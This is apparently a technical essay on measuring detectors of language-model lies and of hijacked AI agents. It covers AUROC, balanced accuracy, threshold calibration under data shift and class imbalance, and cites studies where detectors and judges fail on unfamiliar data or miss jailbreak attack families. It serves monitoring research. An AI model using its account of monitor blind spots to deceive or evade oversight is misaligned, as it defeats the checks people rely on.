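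Detectors of hijacked AI agents (agents that have followed instructions planted by an outsider) can lose their ranking ability completely on unfamiliar data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one benchmark of agents' tool calls and tested them on another, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark.

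The problem arose partly because some detectors were trained without examples of unfamiliar tools, so the placeholder for "unknown tool" had an arbitrary effect on the score. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed the resulting reversals when Abbasi and colleagues tested on unseen tools within the first benchmark. But thresholds also failed for a detector without that placeholder, so a change of subject was enough to shift its scores.

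A prompted judge has no training datasets to overfit, which seems to help on unfamiliar data. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, a released judge trained on neither benchmark scored 0.930 on the second. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger prompted models often beat their fine-tuned detectors on new lie types.

Judges can also fail on unfamiliar data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a model's reply is harmful, using replies produced under adversarial attack. Their ROC curves stayed close to the diagonal, so no threshold would have raised their balanced accuracy far above chance.

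### False positive budgets on real prompts

Choosing a threshold to meet a false positive budget requires no labelled lies, but the false positive rate will exceed the budget if the benign items in the test score higher than those in the calibration set.

*Beyond AUROC* tested whether thresholds hold on unfamiliar data, using five detectors of malicious prompts on four small, older language models. It set the thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts to limit the false positive rate (FPR) to 5%. The only FPR it reported for other Dolly prompts was close to that limit. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, a detector named MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection from real users, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% limit.

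Chance can't explain most of this. Even with a calibration set of only 200, an unlucky draw should rarely push the observed rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations were above that. Calibrating MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower FPR than calibrating on Dolly did. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference.

One cause can be avoided by taking calibration data from a source that wasn't used to build the detector. MTK and one of the other detectors, a linear probe, had used different Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Benign text from a source used to build the detector probably scores unusually low, even if the individual prompts are new. Detectors that had not used Dolly also overshot, so this can't be the only cause.

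To fix this, *Beyond AUROC* set the threshold again on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK then flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of other benign ToxicChat prompts, which is close to the budget, but the TPR fell. For the linear probe on Llama-2, the FPR fell from 19.8% to 4.0%, the average TPR over 12 attack families fell from 0.954 to 0.705, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.83. As in the running example, the threshold that exceeded the budget had the better balanced accuracy. An entrant judged on balanced accuracy would therefore have preferred the Dolly threshold, while a company that blocks flagged prompts would have preferred the new one.

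After recalibration, the average TPR for MTK was between 0.55 and 0.74, but individual results were very uneven. The table gives the TPR for three attack families, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.114 (0.942) | 0.002 (0.918) | 1.000 (0.981) | 0.026 (0.850) |
| Zulu | 0.034 (0.902) | 0.752 (0.975) | 0.688 (0.958) | 0.108 (0.866) |
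| AutoDAN | 0.936 (0.969) | 0.956 (0.984) | 0.108 (0.925) | 0.744 (0.961) |

On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one SAA prompt in 500 at an FPR of 3.2%. The running example has almost the same AUROC and would catch 56% of lies at that FPR. The difference comes from how tightly the scores cluster. Suppose every SAA prompt had the same score, higher than 91.8% of benign prompts. AUROC would be 0.918, but the detector would catch none of the SAA prompts until the threshold was low enough to give an FPR of 8.2%, at which point it would catch them all.

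On Llama-2, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR for SAA from 0.114 to 1.000. When a family's scores cluster just below the threshold, a small error in the threshold determines whether the detector catches nearly all of the family or almost none of it. A builder can check for this by recording the TPR at FPRs slightly above and below the budget. The perfect result on Mistral is also fragile. Over 50 random seeds, which changed the reference prompts among other things, the median TPR for SAA was 0.303.

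Changing only the wording and format of benign items may be enough to push a detector over its false-positive budget. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a detector that flags an AI agent's email reply when it closely resembles the records the agent retrieved, because the agent may be passing on a planted instruction. Legitimate replies sometimes resemble those records too, for example when the user has asked for a quotation.

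Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, and set each model's threshold just above the fourth-highest score. That rule allows up to three false positives, but it gave none for either model, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, the thresholds flagged 15 (8%) for gpt-6-luna and 69 (36%) for gpt-6.1-sol. The detector also caught only one of 19 gpt-6-luna replies that did pass on an instruction, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

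The new replies involved the same four tasks as the old ones, but the request wording and the record format had both changed, so Xiao can't say which change mattered. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test data used the same request wordings, the test had no false positives.

The 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies to each, so they are far from independent. The 15 false positives for gpt-6-luna could have come from just two templates. If the new templates were the same kind as the old ones, the two highest-scoring templates of the 48 would both land in the test about a quarter of the time. The 69 false positives for gpt-6.1-sol must have come from at least nine templates, and under the same assumption the nine highest-scoring templates would all land in the test less than once in a thousand times. The result for gpt-6.1-sol is therefore much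 stronger evidence of a shift. A builder with similar data should count templates rather than replies to judge whether a calibration set is large enough.

### Assembling varied development data

A rehearsal needs development datasets that differ from each other at least as much as the test data may differ from all of them. EleutherAI's gauntlet of 28 distributions is a good example of how to assemble such datasets quickly. The team took some from existing collections of lies (Liars' Bench and the data of Cooney and colleagues). It adapted scenarios from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two public tests of false and invented answers, and from the insider-trading experiments that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. It also built several controlled sets, including some that vary only the form of the deceptive claim.

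Controlled datasets are especially useful for diagnosing why a detector's scores shift. If two datasets differ only in the form of the claim, the builder knows that this difference caused the shift, whereas a shift between datasets that differ in topic, length, model and kind of lie could come from any of the four.

The gauntlet averages 220 rows per distribution. With 110 lies and 110 honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.025, small enough to detect a drop of 0.10. This sample is too small to check a 1% FPR budget, because a detector that met the budget would flag only about one of the 110 honest replies. The builder can easily add honest replies to the datasets where the FPR matters most.

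The honest items should be as varied as the lies. EleutherAI included hallucinations, false statements that a model may well believe. A belief-based definition doesn't count these as lies, so a detector that only checks facts will wrongly flag them. Other honest items worth including are true denials of knowledge, discussions of fraud or lying, long hedged answers, and replies from models that weren't used to build the detector. Each dataset should contain both lies and honest replies from the same source. Otherwise the detector can learn to recognise the source, as Fomin's probes probably did, and the builder can't compute an AUROC or a threshold loss for that dataset.

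Training on varied data may not help a detector on unfamiliar data. Hopkins and colleagues combined several lie datasets for training and found no improvement on new lie types. EleutherAI's experience with probes also suggests that a single detector trained on all the data may do badly on subtler lies. A varied collection may be most useful for showing the builder where the detector fails.

Labels become less reliable as the collection grows, because each source defines a lie differently. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed, mostly in the settings where a model agrees with the user. If every detector does poorly on a dataset, the labels may be bad, and reading 20 or 30 of its transcripts is a quick way to check. It is also sensible to leave a few datasets untouched until the design is final.

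### Correcting for a shift

If the rehearsal shows a large threshold loss, the builder can try to adjust the threshold to each new dataset. Every way of doing this relies on an assumption about what has changed.

One option is to standardise each dataset's scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then apply the same threshold everywhere. This needs the whole batch of test transcripts but no labels. In the running example, when half the replies are lies, the best threshold on the standardised scores is 0, so the detector flags everything above the dataset's mean. Another option is to collect some honest replies from the new setting and shift the threshold by the change in the mean score of honest replies. The table compares both options with a fixed threshold of 1.0.

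| Test data | Threshold stays at 1.0 | Scores standardised | Threshold moves with honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half lies, nothing changes | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Half lies, all scores 1 higher | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 15% lies, scores unchanged | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| 15% lies, all scores 1 higher | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| Half lies, only honest scores 1 higher | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.671 |

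Standardising assumes that the new dataset contains about the same share of lies as the development data. If the share is 15%, the lowest mentioned earlier for the hidden datasets of Aletheia's Quest, using the dataset mean sets the threshold 0.7 too low. Standardising then helps only if the scores have shifted by more than 0.7. Standardising is a batch rule, like flagging the top half, and the builder has to report it as one.

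Honest replies from the new setting are more dependable because the share of lies doesn't affect them. Correcting for a simple shift takes only a few. In the running example, the mean score of 25 honest replies has a standard error of 0.2, and an error of that size lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.005. Keeping the false positive rate to 1% or 5% takes hundreds more, because the builder then has to estimate the top of the honest score distribution rather than its middle.

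This correction assumes that the scores for lies and honest replies have shifted by the same amount. In the last row of the table, only the honest scores have risen, and the correction moves the threshold to 2.0, which keeps the FPR at 0.16 but lowers the TPR to 0.50. Leaving the threshold at 1.0 would keep the TPR at 0.84 but raise the FPR to 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the same either way, but a team with few reviewers would much prefer the correction's lower FPR.

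The builder usually can't tell from unlabelled scores alone which of these situations applies. Suppose half the development data are lies and the average score on a new dataset is 0.5 higher. The threshold should move from 1.0 to 1.5 if all the scores rose by 0.5, but stay at 1.0 if the share of lies rose from 50% to 75%. The variance of the scores would be 2.00 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. With 400 transcripts, the estimate of the variance has a standard error of about 0.12, so the two cases are hard to tell apart even for someone who knows that the curves are normal.

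An automatic alarm for changes in the scores has the same limitation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The alarm detected 87% of the artificial shifts, after about 40 items on average. But most of the shifted texts were harmful and the reference texts were benign, so the alarm may have responded to a higher share of positives. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the alarm had been recalibrated on similar traffic. Such an alarm is a good reason to label some new transcripts, but not to move the threshold automatically.

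Entrants in a competition with hidden test data often have none of that data. They can find the lowest threshold that keeps each development dataset within the false positive budget, then use the highest of these thresholds. If the test dataset is like one more random draw from the same pool as the K development datasets, the chance that it needs a higher threshold is 1/(K + 1). That chance is 3.4% with 28 separate sources of honest replies and 17% with Fomin's five benign datasets. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 datasets. Closely related datasets count as fewer than their actual number, and the guarantee doesn't cover a test dataset from outside the pool.

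This protection can make the detector miss many more lies. For datasets A, B and C above, a 5% FPR budget requires thresholds of 1.64, 2.14 and 3.64. Using 3.64 everywhere keeps the FPR within budget on all three, but the detector catches only 5% of the lies in A. If one dataset needs a much higher threshold than the others, it is usually better to find out why its honest replies score so high and change the detector.

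A detector can also abstain on uncertain items. Suppose the builder of the running example expects the scores to rise by between 0 and 1. The detector could flag items scoring 2.0 or more, clear those below 1.0 and pass the rest to a person. If half the items were lies, it would decide 76% of all items, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 on those, whether the scores stayed the same or rose by 1. The builder has to report both the share of items decided and the balanced accuracy on them, because a detector can reach almost any accuracy by abstaining on enough items.

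Abstaining helps only if the uncertain range covers the scores where the detector is likely to be wrong, and a shift in the data can change which scores those are. After an alarm, Leong's system gives more weight to the calibration items that most resemble the new ones, to correct for the shift. For three of the four classifiers, the new texts were so easy to tell from the old that every calibration item got the same minimum weight, so the correction had no effect. Compressing the texts' numerical representations to 32 dimensions first helped on the one kind of shift where Leong tried it, but he says the method often fails.

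Competitions such as Aletheia's Quest require a decision on every transcript. In the example, deciding the uncertain items by coin flip would give 0.790 overall. A single threshold of 1.5, in the middle of the uncertain range, would give 0.812 at either end of the expected shift and more in between.

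## What class imbalance does to the two metrics

One of the hidden datasets in Aletheia's Quest contained 15% lies and another 76%. If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, this difference doesn't change the expected AUROC or the expected balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold. It does change precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, and usually plain accuracy.

### Why prevalence drops out

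Let S₁ be the score of a randomly chosen lie, S₀ the score of a randomly chosen honest reply, and π the prevalence of lies. At a threshold t,

TPR = P(S₁ ≥ t) and FPR = P(S₀ ≥ t), so

balanced accuracy = (P(S₁ ≥ t) + 1 − P(S₀ ≥ t)) / 2

Each probability concerns one class alone, so π does not appear. It is also absent from AUROC, which compares one item from each class:

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

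On a finite test, AUROC is an average over all pairs of one lie and one honest reply. Every pair has the same expected value, so the expected AUROC is the same whether the test holds 200 lies or 20.

The formulas for accuracy and precision do contain π:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Accuracy stays the same as prevalence changes only if the detector gets equal shares of both classes right. In the running example, this happens at the threshold of 1.0, where accuracy is 0.841 at any prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes another example, a classifier that gets 60% of each class right. When the data go from an even split to three negatives for every positive, its accuracy stays at 0.6, while its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

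In a more typical case from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), AUROC stays at 0.934 when prevalence drops from 50% to 5%, but precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%. Cooney and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for their lie detectors because it does not depend on the proportions of lies and honest replies in each testbed.

This holds only if the test keeps the same kinds of lies and honest items. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) adds that deleting some negatives from a finite dataset preserves their distribution only approximately, so the measured AUROC will still change slightly.

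### Thresholds that drift towards the majority class

Prevalence in the development data can do much more harm than prevalence in the test data, because it can move the threshold. This happens when a builder trains a detector on imbalanced data to output probabilities and then flags every example that scores 0.5 or higher.

In the running example, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at score s is 2s − 2. With 5% lies there are 19 honest replies for every lie, so the probability of a lie reaches 0.5 only where

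2s − 2 = ln 19 = 2.94, which gives s = 2.47.

The table shows how far the threshold moves at other prevalences. Accuracy is for a test with the same prevalence as the development data.

| Lies in development data | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.461 | 0.018 | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.721 |
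| 5% | 2.47 | 0.318 | 0.007 | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.656 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.548 |

The AUROC is 0.921 in every row because the scores are the same throughout. With 5% lies, an accuracy of 0.96 is only 0.01 better than flagging nothing, and the detector misses two thirds of the lies. A builder who compared thresholds by accuracy on these data would reject a threshold of 1.0, which gives an accuracy of 0.841. Using the prevalence as the cut-off, as described earlier, brings the threshold back to 1.0.

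The drift goes the other way when lies are the majority. If 76% of the development data were lies, the 0.5 cut-off would correspond to a score of 0.42. The detector would flag 34% of honest replies, and balanced accuracy would be 0.80.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give a general formula for two normal curves with equal spreads. Apart from an adjustment for the amount of training data, the share of the minority class that a 0.5 cut-off misses is

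Φ(−Δ/2 + ln η / Δ),

where Δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and η is the number of majority items for each minority item. The detector misses half of the minority once ln η reaches Δ²/2. In the running example that takes about seven honest replies per lie, a prevalence of 12%. If the means were four standard deviations apart, it would take about 3,000 honest replies per lie. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for mediocre detectors, which in lie detection means most of them.

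Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also varied the imbalance of a genomic dataset from 1:1 to 1:400. The TPR for the rare class collapsed, and did so at lower imbalance for models such as logistic regression than for ensembles of decision trees. Their claim that the lowest achievable error rate rises with imbalance is wrong by their own formulas, which give 0.159 for the running example at an even split and 0.040 at 19 to 1. The total error falls because mistakes on a rare class add little to it.

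Moving the threshold corrects only the drift. A detector trained on very few lies may also produce worse scores, in which case its AUROC will be lower too.

### Standard errors when one class is small

Prevalence does not change the expected value of either metric, but it changes how far a measured value may be from it. With n₁ lies, n₀ honest replies and a threshold fixed beforehand, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

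½ √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

At the best threshold in the running example, the standard error of balanced accuracy is 0.018 with 200 lies and 200 honest replies. With 20 lies and 380 honest replies it is 0.042, so a detector whose true balanced accuracy is 0.84 could plausibly score 0.76 or 0.92. Those 400 items give no more precision than 76 items split evenly between lies and honest replies. Even an unlimited number of honest replies would only reduce the standard error to 0.041, whereas 20 more lies would reduce it to 0.030.

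The usual formula for AUROC comes from James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, who published it in 1982. With A for the AUROC, the standard error is

√( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random lies both score above one random honest reply, and Q₂ is the probability that one random lie scores above two random honest replies. Both are 0.866 in the running example. The standard error is then 0.013 with 200 items in each class and 0.030 with 20 lies and 380 honest replies.

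Builders don't usually know Q₁ and Q₂. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which they derived from exponential score distributions. The approximation works well enough for the even split, where it gives 0.014, but for the imbalanced test it gives 0.042, which is 40% too high.

A method that Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988 avoids the assumption. For each lie, the builder calculates the share of honest replies that score below it, and for each honest reply, the share of lies that score above it, with ties counting half. The squared standard error is

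(variance of the lies' shares)/n₁ + (variance of the honest replies' shares)/n₀

The AUROC of 0.854 for the ten replies in the opening section has a standard error of 0.13. The method also works for two detectors scored on the same transcripts, where the errors are correlated.

With very few positives, random guessing can produce a high AUROC. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. The mean AUROC stayed near 0.5, but at the extreme ratios the runs above 0.5 exceeded it by about 0.25 on average. A test with a single positive would also give an average excess of 0.25, because a random detector's AUROC is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

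### Precision when lies are rare

A user who reads flagged transcripts wants to know what fraction of the flags are right. A detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a balanced accuracy of 0.9, but if 1% of replies are lies, only about 8% of its flags are right.

Knowing that balanced accuracy is 0.9 does not even fix the precision at a given prevalence, because different pairs of rates have the same average:

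| TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 50% lies | Precision at 1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

These detectors look much alike on an evenly split test. When 1% of cases are lies, about one in 20 of the top-row detector's flags is correct, compared with nearly half of the bottom-row detector's. AUROC doesn't show this difference either, because it isn't calculated at a particular threshold.

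Abbasi and colleagues measured precision for detectors of hijacked AI agents. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision at the threshold set in training was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. That precision implies the detector was about four times as likely to flag an attacked session as a legitimate one. On an evenly split test, the same threshold would have given a precision of 0.80. The released judge that did well on an unfamiliar benchmark (AUROC 0.930) would have had a precision of only 0.096 under its own decision rule at the same 2% attack rate.

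Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations, none of which varied the share of attacks. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, probably a far larger share than a security team would see.

Precision also varied when Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of "hard negatives", legitimate cases that resemble attacks. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. At a fixed TPR, that range implies a threefold difference in the FPR, so balanced accuracy would also have changed.

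### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers conclude from numbers like these that AUROC is the wrong metric for imbalanced data. They prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) at every threshold. They summarise the curve by the area under it, usually calculated as average precision.

Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for precision-recall curves. They simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.8, the first of which ranked many positives at the very top. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the score distributions they chose imply that, at a threshold catching 200 positives, the first detector also flags about 16 negatives and the second about 540. The precision-recall curves showed this difference clearly.

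A reanalysis of tools for finding microRNA genes showed that which tool ranks higher can depend on the metric. In a dataset with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that imbalance does not inflate AUROC. In their simulations, median AUROC stayed the same from an even split to 1 positive in 100, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. They accept that the total area under the ROC curve can't tell the two kinds of detector apart, but they recommend measuring the area under only its left part, for example up to an FPR of 0.1. This partial area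 separates Saito and Rehmsmeier's two detectors, whose average TPRs in that region are 0.45 and 0.18, and it still does not depend on prevalence.

Even on balanced data, AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so imbalance does not cause the weakness that Saito and Rehmsmeier found.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, then

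AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

where E is the average over positives and F(t) is the share of all items that score above t. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where F(t) is small.

The ten replies from the opening section show the effect. Raising the score of the lie at 0.4 to 0.45 removes the tie and gives an AUROC of 0.875 and an average precision of 0.854. Swapping the honest reply at 0.7 with the lie just below it raises AUROC by 0.042 and average precision by 0.063. Swapping the honest reply at 0.5 with the lie just below it raises AUROC by the same amount, but average precision by only 0.033.

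McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice on which mistakes matter to the user. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring items will be followed up, as in choosing molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for screening, where missed cases are the main worry. They also warn that selecting models by the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which positives are common, to the detriment of groups in which they are rare.

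McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that said the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which discusses both curves but does not say that the area under either one is the better metric.

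The claim is still in circulation. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because many false positives may still amount to a low FPR. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for a similar reason. To compare American states, it rescales average precision (AP) to

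(AP − π) / (1 − π)

and calls the result prevalence-neutral.

Richardson and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling of average precision and found that it does not remove the effect of prevalence. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), the score distributions were the same at 50% and 1% prevalence. AUROC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The rescaled values are 0.77 and 0.35, so a state with fewer collisions would still seem to have a much worse detector. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, offers the area under a precision-recall-gain curve as an alternative, which transforms both axes to reduce the dependence on prevalence.

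Other recent authors make narrower claims that are easier to defend. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which is about finding a rare heart condition, uses average precision to select models because screening depends on the top of the ranking. It also reports AUROC and acknowledges that average precision is not comparable between datasets with different prevalences. Hermary and colleagues also consider the precision-recall area useful, but note that on a common image benchmark where 90% of the items are anomalies, random guessing gets an area of about 0.90.

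Both sides can agree on the mathematics of the metrics. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, whereas average precision does, and it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The claim that AUROC is "optimistic" is about how people use it. A reader may not realise how many false alarms an FPR of 0.16 means when negatives are plentiful. McDermott and colleagues grant that this can be a communication problem, though it gives no reason to rank models by a different metric.

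Average precision is a poor headline figure for an undisclosed test. A detector that guesses would get about 0.15 on the Aletheia's Quest dataset with 15% lies and about 0.76 on the one with 76%, and neither share indicates how often models lie in use. The organiser's choice of prevalence can even change which detector wins. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse as prevalence changes, both by precision-recall area and by F1, which combines precision with the TPR. Among the detectors above with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the one with a TPR of 0.99 has a higher F1 than the one with a TPR of 0.81 at 50% lies (0.91 against 0.89), but a much lower F1 at 1% lies (0.10 against 0.58).

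### Reporting precision when the prevalence is unknown

A builder can report precision without knowing the prevalence by calculating it for a range of values. The calculation needs only the TPR and FPR at the submitted threshold. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends plotting the result with prevalence on a logarithmic scale, so that 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally far apart. In the running example, the values at three thresholds are:

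| Threshold | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 50% lies | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best balanced accuracy) | 0.841 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1.64 (5% false positive budget) | 0.794 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 2.33 (1% false positive budget) | 0.681 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.036 |

If there is room for only one number, the prevalence at which half of the flags are right is a convenient choice. It equals FPR/(TPR + FPR), which is 16% at the threshold of 1.0 and 2.6% at 2.33. If lies are rarer than that, most flags will be false alarms.

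These figures need error ranges, which can be very wide at low prevalence. Suppose the builder estimated the 1% FPR from two flags among 200 honest replies. The 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. At 1% lies, precision could then be anywhere from 10% to 76%, even if the TPR were known exactly. With 100 flags among 10,000 honest replies, precision would be between 24% and 32%. If the detector flagged none of the 200, the formula would give a precision of 100% at every prevalence, although the true FPR could be as high as 1.5%. The builder should then use that upper limit to calculate precision.

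The best mix of lies and honest replies in a test depends on what the organiser wants to estimate. If the test has few lies, adding more makes the estimate of balanced accuracy more reliable. Estimating precision at a low FPR usually requires many more honest replies. Neither estimate requires the test to match the prevalence of lies in real use, and Brabec and colleagues argue against discarding items to match it. An organiser who expects 1% lies in use and keeps only two lies for every 198 honest replies can hardly measure the TPR. It is better to keep all the lies and use 1% as the prevalence in the formula for precision.

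Average precision can also be calculated for a chosen prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues compute precision at every threshold from the TPR, the FPR and the chosen prevalence, and weight each value by the increase in TPR at that threshold. They report the result for attack prevalences of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Unlike ordinary average precision, these values can be compared between test sets with different shares of attacks, as long as the attacks and legitimate sessions are of the same kinds.

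Once the detector is in use, rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share gives a rough estimate of the prevalence:

prevalence ≈ (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the detector in the running example flags 20% of replies at a threshold of 1.0, about 6% of all replies are lies. An FPR measured on 200 honest replies has a standard error of 0.026, which alone gives this estimate a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. When lies are rare, labelling a random sample of the flagged replies estimates the precision more directly.

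## Reading balanced accuracy and AUROC side by side

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold but AUROC does not, so comparing the two on the same transcripts can often show whether a poor result comes from the scores or from the threshold. The table shows four results that EleutherAI published for Iris, one of the two validation sets in Aletheia's Quest. The three probe results come from the organisers' baselines.

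| Detector | Suspect model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | Qwen | 0.992 | 0.965 | Good ranking, suitable threshold |
| Mean probe | Nemotron | 0.475 | 0.500 | No useful ranking |
| Did-you-lie probe | Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | Good ranking, bad threshold |
| Did-you-lie probe | Gemma | 0.338 | 0.500 | Reversed ranking |

The three probe results have the same balanced accuracy but need different fixes. A detector that flags nothing gets 0.5 whatever its scores are, so balanced accuracy can't distinguish the three cases. The did-you-lie probe on Qwen needs a new threshold, but changing the threshold probably can't fix the mean probe on Nemotron.

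An AUROC slightly below 0.5 is usually noise. With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of 0.029, so any value from about 0.44 to 0.56 is consistent with guessing. The mean probe's 0.475 falls in that range and is not evidence of a reversed ranking. The did-you-lie probe's 0.338 on Gemma, however, is more than five standard errors below 0.5.

Changing the sign of that probe's scores would raise its AUROC on Iris from 0.338 to 0.662. But on Notus, the other validation set, it would lower the same probe's AUROC on Gemma from 0.705 to 0.295. The layer can matter as much as the dataset. Al Zami and colleagues trained two probes on Llama with the same method and tested them on questions about hazardous subjects. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

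An AUROC near or below 0.5 does not rule out a useful threshold. If 40% of the lies score above every honest reply and the other 60% score below every honest reply, AUROC is 0.4. A threshold just above the honest replies still gives a balanced accuracy of 0.70. There is a limit to this, because every flagged lie outscores every unflagged honest reply:

AUROC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR) ≥ TPR − FPR

Balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + AUROC)/2. For the mean probe on Nemotron, this limit is 0.74, well above chance, so the scores are worth plotting before the probe is discarded.

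### Yes-or-no answers used as scores

Some detectors return only a verdict. A researcher can still calculate an AUROC by scoring each flagged item 1 and every other item 0, but the result is just the balanced accuracy. A random lie outscores a random honest reply if the detector flags the lie and not the honest reply. The two tie if it flags both or neither. With ties counting half,

AUROC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2.

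Al Zami and colleagues give a real example, again from Llama's answers about hazardous subjects. Nearly all the lies there are denials of knowledge, so they scored each reply only by whether it was a denial, which gave an AUROC of 0.916. Denials made up 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. The TPR is therefore 0.899, the FPR is 0.068, and balanced accuracy is also 0.916.

Turning scores into verdicts usually lowers AUROC. In the running example, it would fall from 0.921 to 0.841, even with the best threshold. Entrants in a competition ranked by AUROC should therefore submit raw scores. For the same reason, comparing a judge's verdicts with a probe's continuous scores by AUROC puts the judge at a disadvantage.

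If a published AUROC and balanced accuracy agree to three decimals, the detector's scores may have been little more than yes-or-no verdicts. In one of the organisers' baselines, a model was prompted to evaluate transcripts itself, and the AUROC and balanced accuracy were identical in three of the six combinations of dataset and suspect model (0.497, 0.500 and 0.482).

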